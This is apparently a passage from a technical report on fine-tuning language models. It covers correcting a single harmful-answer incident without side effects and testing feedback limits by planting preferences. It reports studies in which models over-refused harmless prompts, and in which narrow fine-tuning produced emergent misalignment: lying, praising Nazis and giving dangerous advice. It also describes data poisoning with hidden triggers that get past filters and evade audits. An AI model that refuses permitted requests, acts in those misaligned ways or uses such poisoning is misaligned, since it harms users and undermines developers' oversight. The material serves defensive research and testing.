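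A developer could instead train a separate specialist model on each source, stop each at its own KL allowance, and merge them. For small moves, keeping to a fixed allowance $K$ for a reward with standard deviation $\sigma$ requires $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. This divides the reward by its standard deviation, so it magnifies noise as GDPO does. The developer can correct for this by giving less trusted sources a smaller allowance. Each source's effect grows with the square root of $K$, so user ratings with a quarter of the annotators' allowance would have half the effect.

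## Correcting one incident without changing unrelated behaviour

After a harmful answer or a public complaint, a developer may train the model on a small dataset about that incident. The limits in the previous section control how far such training moves the model, but not which behaviour changes. The model may overcorrect, for example by refusing harmless questions that resemble the incident. It may also behave differently on subjects the dataset doesn't cover.

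### Overcorrection

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. A few hundred, or about 3% of the data, made the model substantially safer. With too many, it also refused safe prompts that looked like unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" Their test for this had only 50 safe prompts, so each refusal moved the result by 2 percentage points.

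Released models can be overcautious too. OpenAI acknowledged in its March 2026 announcement, *GPT-5.3 Instant*, that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely and could sound preachy on sensitive topics. The announcement doesn't show that a single incident dataset caused this behaviour.

The wording of the examples matters as well as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a refusal into the statement that the model won't help and the explanation of why. The statement was one cause of false refusals, while details of the request in the explanation affected how well the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. An incident example should therefore explain what is dangerous about the particular request rather than rely on a stock apology.

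Training on harmless examples can teach the model which requests a correction doesn't apply to. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), using general instructions as the harmless examples left the model refusing many harmless prompts. Harmless prompts built from the innocent parts of harmful prompts worked better, and fewer were needed. After an incident involving an overdose, such prompts might ask about the same medicine's normal dose or how to store it.

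Generating the answers automatically can miss the worst cases. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each harmless prompt that looks like an attempt to get round a model's safety training, then keeping one that isn't a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of prompts produced at least one usable answer. If every prompt had been equally likely to be refused, 99.9% would have produced one. The model refused the other 9% of prompts all four times. Those prompts account for about half of all its refusals, and this method drops them, so people should write the answers to them.

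### Broad change from narrow data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from narrow bad examples to general bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

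Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and from reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate advice. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice makes the malicious ones more likely to appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. They found that misalignment depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. Changing only the format of the data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average.

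In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs on insecure code. Training on other data can be much more harmful, as the legal advice results below show.

An incident dataset normally contains good answers, so these experiments are mainly a warning about careless corrections. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. For health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment, compared with 75% for code.

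Training on good examples can also change a model's behaviour beyond those examples. When Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, fewer than 150 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments was largely due to a difference in response length. A developer should therefore make incident examples about as long as ordinary answers, or the model may learn to write shorter answers instead of safer ones.

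### Why the general change is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) suggest that harmful behaviour spreads because becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the parameters than becoming harmful on one subject, and the result is more stable. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) summarise this explanation in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.

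The log-linear policy from the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose every harmful answer has a general feature of strength 3, and harmful legal answers also have a legal feature of strength 1. Training needs to raise the log-odds of a harmful legal answer by 10. Raising only the legal feature's weight by 10 would achieve this without affecting other subjects. Raising the general weight by 3 and the legal weight by 1 also works, since $3\times3+1\times1=10$. This second change is smaller, with a length of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ instead of 10, and it lies in the direction of the training step. But it also raises the log-odds of harmful answers on every other subject by 9.

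Refusals could spread in the same way if the model has a strong general feature for refusing. Training on ordinary helpful answers about other subjects would bring the weight on that feature back down, so the model would have to learn the correction through the narrow feature.

Changing how the learning rate varies during training may not be enough. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules. They found no schedule that clearly reduced general harm while the models learned the advice equally well.

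### The remedies compared

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. Each had 6,000 examples, of which 5,400 were for training. They compared five kinds of remedy:

- A KL penalty, with the original model as the reference.
- A feature-distance penalty, which keeps the model's internal activations close to the original's.
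- Persona-vector steering. A *persona vector* is the average difference between a model's activations when it follows an instruction to be evil and when it follows one to be helpful. Adding this vector during training supplies the evil trait from outside, so the parameters have less reason to move towards it. The developer removes the vector afterwards.
- *Inoculation prompting*, which uses words for the same purpose. Each training example begins with "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and the developer leaves this out when people use the model.
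- Mixing in general data, equal to 5% of the harmful dataset. The researchers either chose it at random or selected examples that deliberately misaligned models found much less probable than the original model did. They removed refusals from the selected data because these led to more incoherent answers.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model and the legal dataset. A good remedy lowers the values in the first two columns and leaves the third high, because the third measures whether the model learned the narrow lesson.

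| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers to legal questions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Good legal answers | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Harmful legal answers, no remedy | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 26.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Persona vector | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
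| Inoculation prompt | 16.5 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
| Random general data | 2.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Selected general data | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 |

Mixing in general data was the only remedy that stopped most of the spread and kept the lesson. The KL penalty and persona vector stopped the spread but also much of the learning. The KL penalty's effect on learning is unsurprising, because the researchers calculated the penalty on the training examples, where it directly counteracts the lesson. A penalty calculated on unrelated prompts might do better, but they did not test one.

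The second row matters most for a developer correcting an incident. Good legal answers barely increased the model's misalignment, but made it five times as likely to answer general questions incoherently. Good code answers raised incoherence to 10.7%.

The remedies also affected harmless tasks. In the operator-swap task, arithmetic symbols exchange meanings, so "+" might mean multiply. The other tasks were answering questions in Faroese and reinforcement learning on school maths problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

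| Training | Operator swap, easiest version | Faroese | Maths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary training | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 29.4 | 39.5 | – |
| Persona vector | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random general data | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected general data | 36.1 | 40.3 | – |

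The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the operator swap, including its two harder versions, but did no harm in Faroese. It may therefore mainly block lessons that contradict what the model already does confidently, which could include corrections to firm habits. The persona vector ruined the reinforcement learning run.

Each figure in these tables comes from a single run, except the maths results, which average three. In Kaczér and colleagues' results, the same KL setting gives 2.2% misaligned answers on the legal dataset in one place and 3.0% in another. The gap between random and selected data is not much bigger than this 0.8-point difference. On the legal dataset, the larger model gave 3.2% misaligned answers with random data and 4.0% with selected data. The evidence for mixing in general data is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of selecting it.

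### What mixing can hide

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. The trained model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt required answers in a Python template like those in the insecure code.

Later training on good data did not fully remove the problem either. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples seemed normal on ordinary questions, but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python template. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an instruction to be evil, even the prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring out misaligned answers.

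A developer wants the lesson from an incident to apply only in certain situations, but the model may link it to the wrong cue, such as the layout of the examples instead of the danger they describe. Kaczér and colleagues averaged their results over all the general questions, which could hide this mistake.

### Penalties that fade during training

The protection a KL penalty provides may not last. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment spreads again after a little training without the penalty. A developer who removes the penalty for the final steps, or later trains the model again without it, may therefore lose that protection.

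*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that a penalty can still be useful if it is strongest at the start. The team trained a small Qwen model on maths solutions written in French. They wanted it to learn the maths but keep answering English questions in English. Their main method kept the penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then reduced it steadily to zero.

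| KL penalty | Replies in French, average during training (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| First pass, then falling to zero | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| First pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

The constant penalty kept only 30% of the improvement in maths, while applying it only on the first pass kept 91%. French hardly returned in the two passes without a penalty. This seems to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding, but a language habit may behave differently from misalignment. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to study misalignment but could not reliably produce it in their models. Their results average three runs, and they don't know why the early penalty works.

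Another option is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, for the open models that became misaligned, the last saved version without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average. Yanagisawa and colleagues stopped when the error on held-out data levelled off, but this did not prevent unwanted traits. A developer who wants to stop early therefore has to test saved versions for side effects, because these won't show up in the training error.

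### A procedure for one incident

Suppose an assistant has told a parent that a dangerous dose of a painkiller is safe for a child. The developer could correct this error with the following steps, each followed by a note on whether it is based on experiment or judgment.

1. Write down what should change and what should not. The model should stop approving overdoses, but it should still answer ordinary questions about doses, and its tone shouldn't change. (Judgment.)

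2. Test the current model on new versions of the incident, harmless lookalikes and unrelated behaviour. The unrelated tests should cover at least refusals, coherence, honesty and agreement with mistaken users. They should include prompts in the same format as the incident data, as well as the unrelated prompts closest to that data in the model's activations. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and harmful behaviour after training. (Experiment supports testing similar formats and nearby prompts. The list of behaviours is a judgment.)

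3. Write about 100 incident examples, the smallest number that Bianchi and colleagues tried. Vary the medicine, wording, format and kind of user, and have a pharmacist check every answer. If the problem persists, try 300 and then 500. (Experiment shows that a few hundred safety examples can be enough and that wrong answers are risky. The starting number and the kinds of variation are judgments.)

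4. Add about 100 harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. (Experiment supports using matched prompts. The equal number is a judgment.)

5. Mix both sets into several thousand ordinary examples. Copying the 5% from Kaczér and colleagues' experiment would add only five general examples to 100 about the incident, too few to cover much unrelated behaviour. The original model can write the ordinary answers. In the 32-billion-parameter model trained on legal data, this reduced incoherent answers from 7.6% to 1.7%, compared with ready-made answers. (Experiment supports mixing and using the model's own answers. The amount is a judgment.)

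6. Apply a KL penalty early in training, then relax it. Save the model often and choose the earliest version that handles new versions of the incident correctly. (Experiment supports both methods separately, but on other kinds of data. Combining them is a judgment.)

7. Repeat the tests from step 2, on several training runs if possible. Detecting a rise in false refusals from 2% to 5% with 80% reliability takes about 600 harmless prompts for each version of the model. A rare fault like the 0.41% above takes about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of appearing even once. If harmless requests suffer, add more lookalikes before adding more incident examples. Repeat the tests after any later training. (The sample sizes are arithmetic, and Soligo and colleagues' experiment supports retesting. How much harm to accept in exchange for the correction is a judgment.)

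## Testing the limits with planted feedback

A developer can test its limits on feedback sources by planting a harmless preference in one source, training the model with and without the limits, and measuring how often each version shows the preference. An outside assessor can run the same test if the developer lets them add feedback and question the trained models. The tester knows in advance what to measure, whereas none of the evaluations behind the GPT-4o launch decision tracked sycophancy.

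### The training runs

Suppose the planted preference is to recommend the hornbeam, a common European tree, when users ask what to plant in a garden. These recommendations are harmless, easy to count with a word search, and rare without the planted feedback. The tester trains four versions of the model: one with neither the planted feedback nor the limit, one with only the planted feedback, one with only the limit, and one with both. Adoption is the rise in hornbeam recommendations that the planted feedback causes. The tester measures it once without the limit and once with it. Fu and colleagues likewise compared each poisoned model with one trained on clean data.

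If the model doesn't pick up the planted preference even without a limit, the test is too weak to show whether the limit works. Whether the model picks it up can depend on the training method. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), a study of privacy in fine-tuned models, used planted examples to measure how much models revealed about their training data. The measurement mostly worked when training adjusted all of a model's parameters, but it didn't always work with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

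As a check, Hillel and colleagues wrote the false examples themselves instead of relying on ratings. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of forced-choice tests, so the training method could teach the claim. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a general benchmark would have missed the change.

A limit that discards data should also be compared with a run that discards the same amount at random. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Phantom Transfer*. They trained models on ordinary-looking answers that carried a hidden liking for a target, such as Catholicism, then asked 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...". GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64% of the time when 10% of the training data was removed at random, and 66% of the time when the data was filtered using a full description of the attack. Rewriting every answer with another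 model lowered the figure only to 44%.

This was an extreme case, because every training example came from a model instructed to love the target. But it shows why the tester should measure the trained model, not just count how many planted examples a filter catches. Draganov and colleagues also asked the model for its least favourites, to check that it wasn't just mentioning the target more often. A hornbeam test should likewise ask which trees to avoid.

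### What to vary

A tester could first vary the number of planted pairs. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes planting 800 private details in a dataset, each repeated a set number of times, for a total of 8,450 examples. Each repetition level used different details, and similar details were kept out of training for comparison. A tester could do the same with preferences, planting one for hornbeams in 10 pairs, one for a knitting stitch in 100 and one for a chess opening in 1,000. A single run would then show how adoption grows with the number of pairs.

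Some preferences are easier to plant than others. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time after training on pro-Reagan data, but Catholicism 12% of the time after training on pro-Catholic data. For Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 6% and 38%. The tester should therefore swap the preferences between levels in later runs.

Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, so the percentage mattered more than the count. Souly and colleagues had found that the count mattered more for backdoors.

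The tester should also vary three other things:

- **Accounts.** The same 200 pairs can come from one account, 20 or 200. A cap on each account should stop the first version but may not stop the others.
- **Consistency.** If 80% of the planted pairs favour hornbeams and 20% oppose them, the net push from 200 pairs is that of 120. Real people are rarely perfectly consistent, so a filter that catches only perfectly uniform accounts would do well in an unrealistic test.
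- **Trigger.** In some runs, the planted pairs should favour hornbeams only when the prompt contains a particular phrase.

Testing three settings each for the number of pairs, the number of accounts and consistency, with and without a trigger, gives 54 combinations. A tester who can't run them all can start with many pairs spread over many accounts, which is the hardest case for most limits.

### Checking a claimed bound on influence

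Researchers already use planted examples to audit differential privacy. If the guarantee holds, nobody can reliably tell from a trained model whether one user's data went into it. Let TPR be the share of models trained with the data that a guesser correctly identifies, and FPR the share of models trained without it that the guesser wrongly picks out. Then

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

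A guesser who beats this limit by more than chance allows has shown that the claimed $\varepsilon$ is false.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, did this for an image classifier with a claimed guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.21$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, which covered single examples, not users. They trained 100,000 models on 60,000 handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They guessed that a model had been trained on the image if its loss on the image was below a threshold they had chosen using separate models.

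The guess was right for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrong for 174 of those trained without it. If the claim were true, 174 false positives would go with at most about 216 true positives. After allowing for chance, the researchers concluded that $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79. The cause was a programming error that made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. They note that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

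Such errors are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. They ran the code on two datasets that differed in one person's data, kept the random numbers the same, and checked whether the internal values changed by more than the code's stated limit. A developer can test a per-user gradient limit the same way before training a model, by planting an account and checking that its contribution stays within the limit.

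A weak planted example makes a bound look safer than it is. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited a system that uses people's private data to select synthetic text. The system's theoretical $\varepsilon$ is 1.695 per user. Attacks with natural text demonstrated an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.68, while random strings raised this to 1.11. These values correspond to $e^{\varepsilon}$ factors of about 2 and 3, compared with the 5.4 that the theory allows.

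Training a thousand large language models for an audit is impractical, so Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski's *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* plants many examples in one run and includes or excludes each independently. For user-level privacy, each planted item would be a whole account. If $\delta$ is negligible and a coin flip decides each inclusion, someone guessing which accounts were included should be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time on average, or 73% at $\varepsilon=1$. With 1,000 planted accounts, more than about 755 correct guesses would refute the claim that $\varepsilon=1$ with 95% confidence. But *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out that for some algorithms, such an audit appears to detect less than the full privacy loss.

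Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, plant 3,000 synthetic texts and hold back 3,000 similar ones. They recommend planting the texts in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use. If developers planted preferences in that run, any that the model adopted would reach users. A separate run with identical settings, which Mitchell and colleagues also consider, is safer.

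### How many answers to check

If the true adoption rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no adoption in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If the model never adopts the preference in 300 trials, the upper bound on the adoption rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no adoption, or about 4,750 with one.

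The trials must be independent. Ten answers to each of 30 questions provide less evidence than answers to 300 different questions, because a model that avoids hornbeams once will probably avoid them again on the same question. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%.

Testing one trained model also can't show how much results vary between training runs. Even if none of five runs with different seeds produces a model with the preference, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that would is still 45%.

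A test set without the trigger provides no evidence about triggered behaviour, however large it is. A model that recommends hornbeams every time it sees the trigger and one that never does will both score zero on it. Randomly sampling real prompts helps little, because if the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none.

The tester knows the planted trigger, so they can run 3,000 prompts that contain it. They should also test related phrases, unrelated phrases and prompts with no added phrase, as Draganov and colleagues did. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has a harder job. Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly about their preferences, and a judge model flagged something wrong in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The method worked much less well when the preference depended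 on a trigger.

### Whether good feedback still gets through

A limit that blocks all unusual feedback will pass every test described so far, so the tester also has to plant unusual feedback that the model should learn, such as a legitimate minority preference or a correct report of a rare danger.

In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues measured this problem in image classifiers trained by federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and a server combines their updates. An attacker supplied pictures of one airline's planes labelled as trucks. An honest participant had the only pictures of another airline's planes, 588 of them, all correctly labelled. A rule called Krum, which accepts only the update closest to the others, rejected the attacker's updates. It also rejected the honest participant's, and the finished model did poorly on that participant's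 planes. Without Krum, the model learned from both the attacker and the honest participant.

Some methods reduce the effect of minority labels on purpose. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) presents one for training image generators, which does so whether the labels are mistakes or differences in taste.

The tester has to know beforehand that the planted minority view is genuine. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined hate-speech judgments from three annotators per post, and could not tell whether a two-to-one split reflected different standards or one person misreading the post. Simulated raters avoid this problem. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers with 80% to 85% consistency. For a planted safety report, the tester can choose a danger that experts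 have confirmed and the model currently misses, then remove any other feedback about it.

A correct report that something is safe is also worth planting. The consistent annotators in Ghafouri and colleagues' study gave stricter harm ratings, so a filter that favours consistency might let warnings through and drop reassurance.

In this invented example, the tester plants three things:

- 200 pairs favouring hornbeams, all from one account.
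- 60 pairs from three pharmacists about a dangerous drug combination.
- 200 pairs from 20 blind users, who want lists instead of tables when they say they use a screen reader.

The strict limit discards feedback on any subject that fewer than 25 accounts cover. The looser limit allows each account 10 pairs per subject, plus any that an outside expert has confirmed. The table shows how often each model gives the planted response to 300 relevant prompts.

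| Limit | Planted feedback | Recommends hornbeams | Warns about the drugs | Uses lists for screen readers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | No | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| None | Yes | 62% | 85% | 80% |
| Strict | No | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Strict | Yes | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Looser | No | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Looser | Yes | 0.7% | 84% | 78% |

Before the test, the developer decided that a limit must keep hornbeam adoption below 3% with 95% confidence and preserve at least 80% of what the model would otherwise learn from the good feedback. The strict limit meets the first requirement, with an upper bound of 1%, but fails the second because it preserves only about 1% of the improvement on drugs and on screen readers. The looser limit meets both. The model trained with it gives two hornbeam answers in 300, for an upper bound of 2.1%, and keeps at least 97% of each improvement.

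The looser limit does well partly because all the hornbeam pairs came from one account. If 20 accounts had supplied 10 pairs each, their feedback would show the same pattern as the screen-reader users' feedback, and a limit that only counts pairs and accounts would admit both groups or neither. The developer would need outside evidence to tell the groups apart, such as feedback from newly recruited screen-reader users.

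### What a pass leaves open

Unlike a planted preference, an attacker who knows the limits can change tactics. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, attackers who could send the server any update they liked got past all five defences by keeping their updates close enough to the existing model. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on federated learning, also found that no rule for combining updates reliably stopped attacks optimised to get through. An annotator who only chooses between answers has much less freedom than an attacker who can send any update. Tramèr and colleagues similarly note that their audit would not have confirmed the privacy claim if the planted image had failed to expose the error, because the guarantee covers every possible image.

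A limit that passes the test on a small model may fail it on a larger one. Draganov and colleagues planted preferences for 30 public figures in Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using the same data and settings. The larger the model, the more of the preferences it adopted. PoisonBench found no such consistent pattern, so a developer can't correct for size with a simple formula and has to repeat at least part of the test on the model it plans to release.

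The people who adjust the limits should not know every planted preference. If they know that the test is about hornbeams, they may end up with a limit that blocks the hornbeam preference and little else. An assessor can avoid this by keeping several preferences secret until the developer has finalized the limits, and by replacing any that become known.
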